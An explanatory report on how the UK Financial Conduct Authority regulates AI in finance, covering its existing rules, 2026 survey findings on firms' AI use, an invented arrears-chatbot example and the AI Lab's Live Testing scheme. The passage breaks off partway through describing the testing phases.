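# The UK Financial Conduct Authority's AI Lab and its approach to AI in finance

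## Who regulates AI in UK finance, and how firms use it

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates how UK financial firms treat their customers and behave in markets. It has written no rules specifically for artificial intelligence. When a bank uses a model to decide who gets a loan, or an insurer offers customers a chatbot, the FCA applies the rules the firm already had to follow. Since October 2024 it has also run an AI Lab, a group of services through which it helps firms develop and test AI systems. Some people in Westminster think this is not enough. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee, which scrutinises the FCA, published a report on whether the financial regulators were doing enough about the risks of AI. It published the regulators' replies in April (Regulation Tomorrow, *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services*, 2026).

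### The regulators and the perimeter

The FCA shares responsibility for regulating finance with the Bank of England. The Bank's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) supervises the financial soundness of banks, building societies, credit unions, insurers and the largest investment firms, checking whether they hold enough capital and could survive a bad year. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee monitors the financial system as a whole. A high-street bank therefore answers to both the FCA and the PRA, while a mortgage broker answers only to the FCA.

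When a lender uses an AI model to approve loans, the FCA is concerned with the applicant, who may be unfairly refused or given a harmful loan. The PRA is concerned with the lender, which could lose a great deal of money if the model underestimates how many borrowers will default. The Financial Policy Committee has to consider the risk that many lenders rent the same model and all lose access to it at the same time. In the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, the committee judged that advances in AI were making cyber and operational risks a more prominent threat to financial stability. It pointed to more sophisticated AI agents, which can plan and take actions with some independence, and to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

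Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, a business needs authorisation, in effect a licence, before it carries on a "regulated activity" in the UK. The Treasury sets the list of these activities, which includes taking deposits, lending to consumers, arranging insurance and advising on investments. The FCA authorises most firms, but the PRA authorises banks and insurers, with the FCA's consent. The legal boundary between activities that need authorisation and those that don't is called the regulatory perimeter. The FCA can set rules for firms inside the perimeter, demand information from them, fine them or withdraw their permission to trade. It has far fewer powers outside the perimeter.

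Whether a firm falls within the FCA's perimeter depends on its activity, whatever technology it uses. A wealth manager that replaces a human adviser with software is still giving investment advice, so it is still inside. The company that built the underlying model is usually outside, because selling software to a wealth manager is not a regulated activity. A general-purpose chatbot that answers a member of the public's question about pensions may also be outside. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out its expectations for AI agents in finance, is addressed to technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. But those expectations have much less force for a company that doesn't need a licence from the FCA.

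Inside the perimeter, much of the FCA's rulebook sets the result or standard that a firm must meet and leaves the method to the firm, an approach usually called principles-based regulation. One of the FCA's Principles for Businesses, for example, requires a firm to take reasonable care to organise and control its affairs responsibly, with adequate risk management systems. The principle doesn't mention software, so a lender that uses a neural network in its decisions has to work out for itself what adequate control of the network would be, and the FCA may later disagree. Such rules don't go out of date when the technology changes, but a cautious firm may not know how much testing they require, and a careless firm can convince itself that it has done enough.

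### Existing regulators instead of an AI law

The FCA's position fits a choice that the government made for the whole economy. In March 2023 ministers published a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, in which they decided against both a new AI regulator and a general AI statute. They asked existing regulators to apply five principles, each in its own field:

- safety, security and robustness;
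- appropriate transparency and explainability;
- fairness;
- accountability and governance;
- contestability and redress, meaning that a person whom an AI decision harms can challenge it and get a remedy.

The principles have no legal force of their own, so the FCA must rely on its powers under financial services law to act on unfairness in an AI system.

The European Union, by contrast, passed one law for all sectors, the AI Act of 2024. It sorts uses of AI by risk and places specific duties on companies that build or use high-risk systems, including those that score individuals' credit or price life and health insurance.

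As of early December 2026 the UK still has no general AI law and no timetable for one, but pressure for such a law has grown. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, described the legal landscape as "patchy and confused" in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). It found that no single body co-ordinates AI regulation across the many regulators involved. It also objected that large technology companies can pass liability on to the businesses that deploy their systems, which in finance are the banks and insurers that the FCA supervises. The government's reply of 20 November stressed the continuing role of specialist regulators, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told Parliament's Liaison Committee that agreement on common international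 principles should come before further national legislation. He is aiming for that agreement at a G20 summit in November 2027.

Narrower AI rules may arrive sooner through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. In October, the Cabinet Office announced in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that the government would consider using the bill to introduce AI protections, including ways to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. Later that month, Smith (2026) reported in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the government had proposed a new clause granting broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. Such powers would do little about a lender's unfair credit model, but they could apply to model developers outside the FCA's perimeter.

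An AI system that deals with customers almost always handles personal data, so its owner also answers to the Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law across the economy. For the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), the Bank and the FCA asked firms which regulations most constrained their use of AI. Data protection and privacy came first, ahead of the FCA's Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. A code of practice on AI from the Commissioner's office still seems to be forthcoming, since Privacy Laws & Business' *UK Report November 2026* (2026) carried an article on what to expect from it.

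The FCA and the Information Commissioner meet the competition authority and the communications regulator, Ofcom, in the voluntary Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum to avoid taking contradictory positions. The forum is probably the UK's closest equivalent to the co-ordinator that the Joint Committee found missing, but it has only four members and cannot write rules or overrule any of them.

### How the FCA reached its position

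The FCA, the PRA and the Bank began with a joint discussion paper, DP5/22, in October 2022. They asked the industry how existing financial rules applied to AI and whether firms needed anything more, such as a legal definition of AI. Their feedback statement, FS2/23, followed in October 2023 and contained no policy proposals. Most respondents saw little use in a regulatory definition. They tended to favour guidance that regulators could update as the technology changed, and they wanted regulators to co-ordinate better, particularly on data.

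Early in 2024 ministers asked regulators to explain how they would put the white paper's principles into practice. The FCA responded that April with its *AI Update*, and the Bank and the PRA sent their own response. The *AI Update* lists the FCA's existing rules under each of the five principles. They include the Consumer Duty for fairness and, for accountability, the Senior Managers Regime, under which named senior people answer personally for defined parts of a firm. The FCA concluded that its existing framework covered the five principles. A list like this can show that some rule applies to every principle, but much of the later argument has been about whether the rules are strong enough and whether a firm reading them would know what to do, which the list can't show.

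The authorities also set up standing talks with industry. The AI Public-Private Forum ran from 2020 to 2022 and produced a final report on data, model risk and governance. Its successor, the AI Consortium, began work in May 2025. The Bank and the FCA run it jointly, and its members include people from private companies. According to Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), the members planned a report for later in 2026 on dependence on a small number of outside model providers, hard cases in credit and trading, the difficulty of explaining what generative AI does, how AI could spread problems through markets, and AI agents. The consortium makes no rules, but its discussions inform supervisors. According to A&O Shearman's *BoE and PRA Response On AI In Financial Services*, the Bank and the PRA made AI a supervisory priority for 2026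 and planned to raise it in their regular dialogue with firms.

### What firms told the regulators in 2026

Most of the evidence on how UK financial firms use AI comes from surveys that the Bank and the FCA ran together in 2019, 2022, 2024 and 2026. They published the latest, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October 2026. It covers responses from 196 firms, including banks, insurers and investment firms. DIGIT's *How autonomous are AI agents in UK finance?* (2026) explains that only 105 of them completed the full survey, which contained the detailed questions about agents.

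The table compares the main results with those of earlier years. "Materiality" is a firm's own rating of how important a system is, based on factors such as its effect on the firm's finances or the number of customers it affects. A "third-party" system comes from an outside supplier.

| | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 58% | 75% | 86% |
| Third-party share of all AI systems | 17% | 33% | 39% |
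| Third-party share of high-materiality systems | – | 35% | 53% |
| High-materiality share of all AI systems | – | 16% | 7% |
| Share of systems in operations and IT | – | 22% | 31% |

The regulators warned against directly comparing the years in the first row, because both the respondents and the scope of the survey had changed. The 2024 results show how the mix of respondents can affect the headline figure. Of the 118 firms that answered that year, 50 were UK banks. The Bank of England found that 95% of insurers used AI, but only 57% of firms in the group that contains payment companies and market infrastructure. At those rates, ten more insurers in the sample would have raised the headline figure from 75% to about 77%, and ten more payments and infrastructure firms would have lowered it to about 74%.

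The 2026 survey was also voluntary, as Whittaker noted in *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* while it was open. Firms with an AI team were presumably more likely to fill in a long questionnaire about AI. The government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* reports that 21% of firms in finance and real estate had adopted AI, based on a separate government survey from early 2025. The Bank and the FCA had found roughly 75% a few months before. The inclusion of estate agents explains part of the gap, but firm size probably explains more, since larger firms across the economy had adopted AI at over twice the rate of smaller ones. The FCA regulates tens of thousands of firms, most of them small, so the 86% figure describes the 196 firms that replied, not the sector. AI use is almost certainly rising, but these figures don't show how fast.

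The types of AI in use have also changed. Generative AI, which produces text, code or images, made up 56% of all reported systems in 2026. In 2024 the regulators counted "foundation models", the large general-purpose models on which most generative AI runs, and these accounted for 17% of uses. The categories do not match exactly, but the shift is too large for a change of label to explain. Use is also concentrated in a few firms. Wraight (2026) reported in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* that almost half the firms had reported ten or fewer AI systems, while the ten heaviest users accounted for 43% of the total. Any percentage of systems therefore depends heavily on those ten firms.

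#### Agents

Of the firms that completed the full survey, 80% had deployed AI agents and another 14% planned to within a year. That sounds like a sector already in the hands of autonomous software. The breakdown by level of autonomy is much tamer, and a firm could report more than one level:

| What the agent may do | Firms reporting it |
|---|---|
| Support a human's decision | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
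| Act with conditional autonomy, with human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with limited real-time human involvement | 2% |

The headline figure of 80% equals the share of firms with agents that support decisions, and these agents leave the choice to a person. The 2% figure represents about two of the 105 firms that completed the full survey. If none of the 91 firms that skipped it had any agents, the share with agents among all 196 would be about 43%.

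Most agents also work well away from the customer. DIGIT lists enterprise productivity and coding as the most common uses. About 16% of firms had agents handling automated communications with customers, or 34% including deployments planned for the coming year. Even including planned deployments, the share was at most 9% for executing trades, initiating payments or approving customer outcomes. So agents that move a customer's money on their own judgement, the difficult case for the FCA, barely existed among these firms in mid-2026. The regulators also reported 2% for full autonomy in 2024, but that was a share of AI uses, not of firms, so the two figures match by coincidence and can't be used to show a trend.

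#### Bought-in systems

Firms' growing reliance on suppliers for their most important AI systems is less reassuring. In 2024, third-party systems made up about the same share of high-materiality systems (35%) as of all systems (33%). By 2026 the shares were 53% and 39%, so a third-party system was about 1.8 times as likely as an in-house one to be rated high-materiality. High-materiality systems fell from 16% to 7% of the total because firms added many minor tools, but Wraight notes that the absolute number of high-materiality systems rose.

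Among respondents, 77% reported deep knowledge of the AI they had developed themselves, but only 24% reported it for third-party AI, and 81% relied on vendor assurances and contract terms. When the regulators asked about governance difficulties, 54% picked applying model risk management (validating, documenting and reviewing models) to models supplied by vendors. A model is hard to validate when the supplier does not disclose its training data and inner workings, and 34% of respondents named limited transparency as a major constraint on buying AI.

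Firms also rely on few suppliers. The three largest cloud and computing providers accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported. The most recent comparison for models comes from the 2024 survey, in which the top three providers made up 44% of all those that firms named, up from 18% in 2022. Dependence on critical third parties was a high or severe concern now for 40% of firms, and 63% expected it to be one over the next one to three years. Even more firms were concerned about attackers exploiting AI-related cyber threats at scale, which 57% rated as a high or severe risk now and 80% over the next one to three years.

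#### Policies and monitoring

Of the firms that completed the full survey, 94% had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring, leakage testing or periodic reviews of their systems. A system can change after a firm approves it, because customers use it in unexpected ways or the vendor updates the underlying model. If the rules prescribed a method, a firm could at least show that it had followed the steps. But the FCA mostly asks about results, and a firm that stops monitoring a system after launch has no good way of knowing what results its customers are getting.

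## How existing financial rules apply to AI

The FCA has no AI-specific rules because, it argues, its existing rules apply to firms whatever technology they use. A lender that misleads a borrower breaks the same rule whether a clerk or a language model wrote the letter. In its 2024 AI Update, the FCA called itself a "technology-agnostic, principles-based and outcomes-focused regulator". Pinsent Masons' *No bespoke rules for AI, FCA re-emphasises* reports that the FCA later reaffirmed this position.

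Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, defended the position in early December 2025 by saying that the technology evolves "every three to six months", according to BCLP's *AI Regulation in Financial Services* (2025). The law firm also linked the FCA's position to government pressure on regulators to support economic growth.

Rathi said the FCA would intervene over "egregious failures that are not dealt with". This offers some reassurance to firms that find and fix their own mistakes, but a chief executive's remarks don't change the rules, and the FCA could still act on a lesser breach. Its supervisors can also demand information, order an independent review at the firm's expense or restrict the firm's business without imposing a fine. Ropes & Gray (2026) therefore advised firms to keep evidence of how their AI governance works in practice.

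### The Consumer Duty

The broadest of the relevant rules is the Consumer Duty. A firm must act in good faith towards retail customers, avoid causing them foreseeable harm, and help them pursue their financial objectives. The Duty then sets four outcomes:

| Outcome | What the firm must aim for | How an AI system could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Products and services | Products meet the needs of the customers they are for | A recommendation model steers people towards an unsuitable loan |
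| Price and value | The price is reasonable for the benefits | A pricing model picks out customers who rarely switch and charges them more |
| Consumer understanding | Customers get information they can understand and act on | A chatbot states a fee confidently and wrongly |
| Consumer support | Customers can get help, complain or leave without unreasonable barriers | A chatbot misses signs of distress and offers no route to a person |

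The Consumer Duty holds a firm to the standard of a prudent firm in the same business, but doesn't guarantee a good outcome in every case. WilmerHale's *AI and the UK Financial Conduct Authority* (2026) concludes that wherever AI influences pricing, eligibility, customer service or product design, firms should test its outputs for fairness, suitability and foreseeable harm, document the tests and fix any problems.

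The Consumer Duty's concept of "foreseeable" harm is hard to apply to AI. *FCA Board Focuses on AI*, by Davis, Maclean and colleagues, notes from the FCA board's minutes that the board itself asked how anyone could "foresee harm" from AI when the Duty was new. A bank can predict that a language model will give some customers wrong answers, because the fault is well known, even if it can't predict which customers. The sensible reading is probably that a firm must plan for such errors in general, with checks that catch them and a way for customers to reach a person.

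Firms must also monitor the outcomes their customers get. On 27 July 2026 the FCA published a review of how firms do this, covering strategy, data and testing, and governance, according to CMS's *FCA Review*. Smaller firms may use a narrower set of indicators if they can show how they identify and address harm, as Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA good and poor practice examples in relation to monitoring consumer outcomes* (2026) explains. AI makes monitoring harder. A manager can read a call-centre script once and know roughly what every caller will hear, but a generative chatbot writes a new answer each time, so someone has to sample the conversations. An industry commentator in Retail Banker International's *Mills Review industry comments* described the Duty as under real strain because outcomes become harder to demonstrate as AI makes more of the decisions.

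The FCA expects firms to take particular care with vulnerable customers, meaning people whose circumstances make them especially susceptible to harm. These circumstances can include illness, bereavement, low income and poor digital skills. FCA guidance requires firms to consider these customers at every stage, and Bird & Bird's *The FCA publishes its expectations of UK financial services firms* applies this to AI.

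### Senior managers and "reasonable steps"

The Consumer Duty binds the firm. The Senior Managers Regime adds a named person. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act, the FCA can take action against a senior manager if it proves that:

- the firm broke a relevant requirement;
- the manager was responsible, at the time, for the part of the business where the breach happened;
- the manager did not take the steps that a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take to avoid it.

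Whether a manager is held responsible for a harmful AI decision depends on what they asked before launch, which results they saw, and what they did about them.

No senior manager role exists specifically for AI. Foot Anstey's *What FCA wants to see from advisers using AI* recounts that the FCA has consulted on whether to create a prescribed responsibility for AI, add it to existing managers' statements of responsibilities, or issue guidance on reasonable steps. The FCA has kept to the existing roles. In a large bank, the head of operations is usually responsible for technology, the chief risk officer for risk controls, and the head of a business line for how it treats customers, so one AI system can easily fall under all three.

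A separate conduct rule requires senior managers to take reasonable steps to delegate to an appropriate person and oversee that person effectively. Software isn't a person, so handing decisions to a model doesn't count as delegation under this rule. BCLP says that delegating to algorithms does not reduce liability.

### Controls, suppliers and resilience

Most of the rules on how a firm runs itself are in the SYSC part of the FCA Handbook. Buzzacott's *The FCA's approach to AI* identifies the chapters that matter most for AI: SYSC 4 on general organisation, SYSC 7 on risk controls, SYSC 8 and 13 on outsourcing and operational risk, and SYSC 15A on operational resilience. The type of firm determines which chapters apply and how strictly.

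The general chapters require clear lines of responsibility and effective processes for identifying, managing and reporting risk. For AI, a firm would need at least a list of its systems, an owner for each, and a way to notice when a system's behaviour changes. Cormac Bradley of the consultancy Broadstone, quoted in Actuarial Post's *FCA paper highlights that AI is not a regulatory free pass*, argued that insurers will need different controls for different uses. A tool that summarises meetings can do less damage than one that informs decisions on claims.

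A bank that outsources an important function stays fully responsible for meeting its regulatory obligations. It must be able to judge the supplier's work, supervise it, and end the arrangement without harming customers. Buying a standard software licence may not count as outsourcing, but paying a supplier to run a customer-facing chatbot probably does. The general control rules apply in both cases. In April 2026 the FCA published findings from its engagement with around 140 firms during 2025. According to MLex's *UK FCA flags challenges overseeing AI use by third-party suppliers in finance* (2026), the FCA called it a "challenge" to judge whether suppliers' AI activities fit a firm's own risk framework, but set no new expectations.

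The operational resilience rules apply to banks, insurers, payment firms and the larger investment firms, among others. Each firm must identify the services whose disruption could cause intolerable harm and set a limit on tolerable disruption for each one. It then maps the people, technology and suppliers behind the service and tests whether it could stay within the limit in a severe but plausible scenario. If a bank's payments service depends on an AI fraud filter, the map should include both the filter and the company that hosts it.

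These rules work best for obvious failures, such as a model going offline. A model that stays online but gives worse answers after an update may not disrupt anything, so the firm has to catch the problem through the monitoring the Consumer Duty requires or through its own risk controls.

### Data protection and equality law

Firms must also comply with data protection law, which the FCA doesn't administer. A firm must tell people when it makes significant automated decisions about them and give meaningful information about the logic behind them (Faegre Drinker, 2025). People can also ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. A firm must carry out an impact assessment where its use of AI to process personal data is likely to create a high risk to individuals (Kennedys, *Deploying AI in financial services in the UK*).

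The old Article 22 of the UK GDPR allowed significant decisions without meaningful human involvement only in limited circumstances. New provisions, which took effect on 5 February 2026 according to GLACIS (2026), allow such decisions more widely, provided the firm offers the required safeguards. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use health data and other sensitive categories of data.

The Equality Act 2010 prohibits discrimination in providing services, including indirect discrimination, where a neutral-looking practice puts people who share a protected characteristic, such as disability or race, at a particular disadvantage and the firm can't justify it. A credit model that isn't given applicants' ethnicity can still discriminate indirectly by relying on postcodes. Firms must also make reasonable adjustments for disabled customers. The Act's protected characteristics only partly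 overlap with the FCA's idea of vulnerability. For example, a recently bereaved customer may be vulnerable without having a relevant protected characteristic.

### The October 2026 paper

On 19 October 2026 the FCA published *AI in financial services*, its first detailed paper on how firms should apply existing rules to AI. The paper collects examples of good practice and areas for improvement from the FCA's contacts with industry, its supervisory work and its AI Lab, including AI Live Testing. The Treasury Committee had asked for comprehensive, practical guidance by the end of the year. As part of its preparation, the FCA reopened an online consultation in May and invited views on what "good" looks like.

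The paper covers the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience (LawFuel, *Law & AI*, 2026). It reports weaknesses in all three areas, which a media alert summarised as weak oversight, unclear accountability and gaps in monitoring (Wraight, *Data Quality for AI Governance*, 2026). On resilience, the FCA warned of a risk of "overreliance" on AI providers, according to a report for the insurance trade (O'Hanlon, *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*, 2026).

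The FCA's wider work on the Consumer Duty illustrates good practice on vulnerable customers. Financial Institutions News describes firms that assess vulnerability at onboarding, renewal and arrears, and that let customers explain a difficulty once and then apply the adjustment every time. Some also report vulnerable customers' outcomes separately, which helps them spot bad trends sooner. Poor practice includes reacting only after a problem appears, and running one-off initiatives with no evidence of what they changed. These examples were not written specifically for AI, but a firm could apply all of them to a chatbot.

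The FCA's October paper of good and poor practices can't create new obligations, because the FCA normally has to consult before it makes rules. The FCA said the examples in a sister paper in July were not intended to introduce new requirements, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes good practice and areas of improvement* (2026). Firms will still treat the October examples as more than suggestions. Lawyers at Latham & Watkins, in an analysis published by LawFuel, expect closer supervision and advise firms to compare each of their AI uses with the good and poor practices. In late November the FCA also published a page of expectations on AI agents.

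### A worked example

Take an invented case. A bank uses a chatbot to help customers who have fallen behind on their loans. It explains their options and sets up repayment plans. The bank reviews 10,000 cases and finds that the chatbot resolved 95% of them correctly, which looks respectable. Then someone splits the results:

| | Cases | Resolved correctly | Failed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
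| Vulnerable customers | 1,000 | 770 | 230 | 77% |
| Other customers | 9,000 | 8,730 | 270 | 97% |
| All customers | 10,000 | 9,500 | 500 | 95% |

Vulnerable customers account for 10% of the cases and 46% of the failures.

No FCA rule sets a pass mark, so the chatbot's 95% score proves neither compliance nor a breach. The 20-point gap between vulnerable customers and others matters far more. It bears on the consumer support outcome, because the customers who most need help are the least likely to get it, and on the duty to monitor, which includes checking whether some groups do worse than others. Never having split the figures by group would not excuse the bank, and once it has split them, further harm is plainly foreseeable. It would be sensible for the bank to send vulnerable customers to trained staff while it repairs the chatbot, and to put things right for all 500 people affected, including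 the 270 who weren't vulnerable.

The bank would also have to sample vulnerable customers more heavily than the rest. A random check of 200 cases would include only about 20 vulnerable customers, with four or five failures among them. The overall success rate would still be roughly 95%, and 20 cases are too few to measure the group's own rate reliably.

Which other rules apply depends on how the chatbot failed. If it set up unaffordable plans, the bank may have broken the FCA's consumer credit rules, which require forbearance towards customers in arrears. If it failed people because of a disability, the Equality Act applies. If it refused plans with no human involved, the rules on automated decisions may apply. A customer who tells the chatbot that the bank has treated them badly may have made a formal complaint, which the chatbot needs to recognise and pass on. Customers who can't resolve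 a complaint with the bank can take it to the Financial Ombudsman Service.

The bank answers to the FCA for all of this. Among its managers, the head of collections is the obvious person to answer for how borrowers were treated, though the heads of operations and risk may also be involved. If the head of collections asked for results by customer group before launch, and moved vulnerable customers to staff within days of seeing the gap, the FCA would struggle to show that she failed to take reasonable steps. It would have a much stronger case if she looked at "95%" on a dashboard for a year and asked nothing further.

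If a supplier built the model, the bank's duties to its customers stay the same but are harder to carry out. The bank needs a contract that entitles it to test results, notice of model updates and enough data to break down outcomes by customer group. It also needs a plan for outages in the supplier's service, since a borrower facing default can't always wait. The bank may be able to recover its losses from the supplier, but only if the contract allows it.

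### Can a firm tell what the rules require?

The chatbot case was easy to judge because the gap was enormous. A gap of two points would be harder to judge because the Consumer Duty sets no threshold for the bank to compare it with. The Duty also doesn't specify how many vulnerable customers should try the chatbot before launch.

Linklaters' *FCA shares AI themes and launches AI test service* reports that participants in the AI Sprint, an FCA event, asked for clarity on how existing rules apply. According to *FCA review into the long term impact of AI*, by the lobby group TheCityUK, some of the group's members wanted non-binding examples built around specific scenarios, while others insisted that any clarification must not become prescriptive rules in practice. Both groups have a point. "Reasonable" conduct depends partly on what competent peers do, and there is little settled practice for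 generative AI. A regulator's examples help to create that practice, and a firm that ignores them will then find it harder to call its own approach reasonable.

David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, argued in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that AI exposes a gap in senior managers' accountability and that the October paper does little to clarify what the FCA expects. His firm had predicted guidance on audit trails and explainability by the end of 2026. The Mills Review left the Senior Managers Regime and the Consumer Duty unchanged in July, though A&O Shearman, in *Report issued by the Mills Review*, expected clarification of how they apply to autonomous AI.

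Rundle's complaint is strongest for bought-in models. Few firms in the 2026 survey reported deep knowledge of these, so many senior managers must be answering for systems that nobody at their firm fully understands. Under the statute, whether vendor assurances plus some testing amount to reasonable steps depends on the facts of each case. This vagueness also protects managers, because the FCA has to prove that a manager failed to take reasonable steps, and a detailed checklist would make that easy whenever the manager missed an item.

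The FCA replies that detailed rules would date quickly. The Consumer Duty, for example, took 26 months to go from first consultation in May 2021 to coming into force in July 2023. On Rathi's estimate, AI would have changed between four and eight times in that time. When the October paper came out, Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, similarly said that AI is moving faster than any regulatory framework was designed to, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA* (2026).

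The speed at which AI changes is a good argument against rules about method, such as a required test for a particular kind of model, but a weaker one against rules about records and responsibility. A requirement to log which version of a model dealt with each customer, or to name one senior manager for each important system, would have made sense in 2021 and still would. The FCA could add a few such rules without predicting how the technology will develop.

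Published enforcement decisions could also supply the missing detail by explaining what a firm did wrong and what it should have done. As of early December 2026, no published FCA enforcement case appears to have centred on a firm's use of AI. Regulation Tomorrow's *AI regulation in financial services* (2025) considered what such actions "might look like". More recently, Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reported that lawyers were warning of supervision and enforcement over failings the FCA had detected at more than 200 firms. A crackdown would be somewhat at odds with Rathi's promise to intervene only in egregious cases, unless many of those firms fail to fix what the FCA found.

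The nearest precedent is a 2018 IT failure at the bank TSB, which did not involve AI. TSB moved its customers to a new platform and locked many of them out of their accounts. The PRA later fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that the bank managed and supervised its outsourcing properly. A senior manager can therefore be fined personally for poor oversight of a supplier. But TSB's customers knew at once that something was wrong, whereas a borrower may never find out that a chatbot put them on the wrong repayment plan.

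## The AI Lab and AI Live Testing

The FCA opened the AI Lab in October 2024 to support firms building new AI models and to learn about the risks and opportunities to inform its own approach, according to Markets Media's *FCA Launches AI Lab* (2024). A firm that is unsure what the rules require of an AI system can work with the FCA through the Lab while it develops or launches the system, rather than finding out through an enforcement case.

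The Lab builds on the Regulatory Sandbox, which the FCA opened in 2016. A firm in the sandbox tries a new product on a limited number of real customers while FCA staff advise on the rules and monitor the test. The FCA later added the Digital Sandbox, where firms develop products using synthetic data (artificial records that imitate real ones). It also added Innovation Pathways, where staff explain how regulation would apply to a planned product. According to the FCA's *What we're learning from firms engaging with our innovation services* (2026), 37% of applications to the Regulatory Sandbox and Innovation Pathways involved AI, up from 31% in 2025.

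### Examples, consultations and early experiments

AI Spotlight requires the least of firms, which apply to present AI projects they are experimenting with. The FCA gets an early look at what may reach the market. According to the FCA's *AI Lab* page, innovators showed their work at its London office on 28 January 2025, and selected projects appear in an online showcase that requires a sign-in. Firms can also apply for joint events with the Monetary Authority of Singapore.

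On 19 November 2026 the FCA (2026) launched a platform of real-world examples of AI in finance, which it calls a world first. This is probably the AI in Finance Observatory, which the FCA and the training company CFTE announced in January. Banks, technology suppliers, consultancies and public bodies can offer examples, provided the project has moved beyond an idea. According to CFTE's *AI in Finance Observatory* page, contributors decide which information is public, anonymous or confidential, and inclusion does not mean the FCA endorses a product. Firms can use the examples to see what their peers are doing, which is somewhat relevant to what counts as "reasonable" conduct. But because contributors volunteer the examples and control what appears, the collection will probably contain far more successes than failures.

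The AI Sprint was a discussion among firms, academics, regulators, technologists and consumer representatives at the FCA's office on 29 and 30 January 2025. Linklaters lists four themes: the request for clarity about existing rules, consumer trust, co-operation between public and private bodies, and a safe place to test AI. The last led to AI Live Testing. In early 2026 the AI Lab's page still listed only this sprint.

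The AI Input Zone is an online questionnaire. The first round opened on 4 November 2024 and ran into January, according to A-Team Insight. In a later round, which closed on 30 January 2026, the FCA sought the views of small firms, usually those with fewer than 100 employees. The round on good and bad practice that began in May helped the FCA prepare its October paper. Respondents get no individual help, but they have a chance to influence the FCA's approach, and the FCA hears from firms that might never apply to a sandbox.

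The Supercharged Sandbox is for firms at the experimental stage. The FCA runs it with the chipmaker Nvidia, adding more computing power, better datasets and more advanced tools to the Digital Sandbox. The first cohort had 23 firms, 11 working on retail products and 12 on wholesale markets and compliance. They included Virgin Money, the savings app Chip and specialists such as Napier AI, which makes software for detecting money laundering. A showcase of AI demonstrations followed in January 2026. That month CFTE (2026) announced that it and the FCA would run a ten-week training programme for AI innovators.

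Investment Week's *Anthropic joins forces with FCA on Supercharged Sandbox* (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had agreed to give the second cohort access to its Claude platform. Small firms get tools they might struggle to afford, the FCA learns what firms can already build, and Nvidia and Anthropic can show their products to potential customers. Synthetic data protects real customers during testing, but a prototype that handles artificial borrowers well may still fail with real ones, who misunderstand questions and leave out important facts.

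### The proposal for live tests

In April 2025 the FCA proposed a service for firms ready to use AI in live markets. *Proposal for AI Live Testing* (2025) noted that most of the AI uses in the FCA's 2024 survey were internal and brought customers little direct benefit. It also raised the technical problem of how a firm could show that an advanced AI model produced good outcomes. The FCA wanted to explore how to measure a model's robustness, how much bias a firm should correct, and whether a firm could use a model whose output nobody could explain.

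In the proposal's example, a lender testing a new credit model could limit the volume of loans, have staff review the model's decisions, and set up a "stop button" procedure. It might agree with the FCA to track approval rates, interest rates and loan terms across regions and demographic groups, along with default rates in good and bad economic times.

The FCA received 67 responses, only 15 of them from regulated firms. The other respondents included consultancies, AI specialists, universities, trade associations and civil society groups. Many firms reported that their prototypes worked but never got any further, which respondents called "proof of concept paralysis". *FS25/5* (2025), the FCA's September feedback statement, reports that firms were held back by uncertainty over whether 90% accuracy was enough or a model needed 95%, whether it should match a human or do significantly better,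 and what they must do when a supplier won't disclose a model's known biases or margins of error. A few respondents also complained that the vagueness of "reasonable steps" slowed decisions, because senior managers feared personal repercussions.

Some respondents wanted the FCA to publish anonymised benchmarks or collect reports of AI incidents. A few asked for a "safe harbour", under which firms that shared their findings, including failures, would get some regulatory comfort. Respondents also wanted the FCA to keep Live Testing separate from its supervision of firms.

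In FS25/5, the FCA promised to consider the suggestions, confirmed that the scheme would go ahead and repeated its commitment to publish an evaluation. It did not settle any of the issues raised, grant a safe harbour or set an accuracy threshold.

### From application to exit

To join Live Testing, a firm needs a mature proof of concept, meaning a working AI system that it plans to deploy within a few months. The FCA's *AI Live Testing Revised Terms of Reference* (January 2026) require the firm to have identified the system's main risks, to have done some testing, and to be able to show how it would test for those risks in live use. The system must matter to financial services, so a recruitment or marketing tool may not qualify. Companies that supply AI models can apply too. A firm that needs FCA authorisation for the activity should normally have it already.

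An FCA panel selects the firms. It looks for a mix of sizes and sectors, and considers how innovative each use is and how much it might benefit consumers and markets. The first round drew 52 applications, according to Advai (2025), the London AI-testing company that is the FCA's technical partner. The FCA chose seven firms. It had planned to close that round on 20 August 2025, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA applications for AI Live Testing are now open* (2025), but extended the deadline to 15 September. It also extended the second round's deadline, from 2 to 24 March (FCA, 2026). It may have wanted more or better applications.

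The work then has three phases:

1. **Discovery.** The firm explains what the system should achieve, how it works, who oversees it and which suppliers it depends on. The firm, the FCA and Advai discuss the key risks and the controls for them.
2. **Framework validation.** The FCA and Advai assess whether the firm's tests, safeguards and monitoring plans address those risks.
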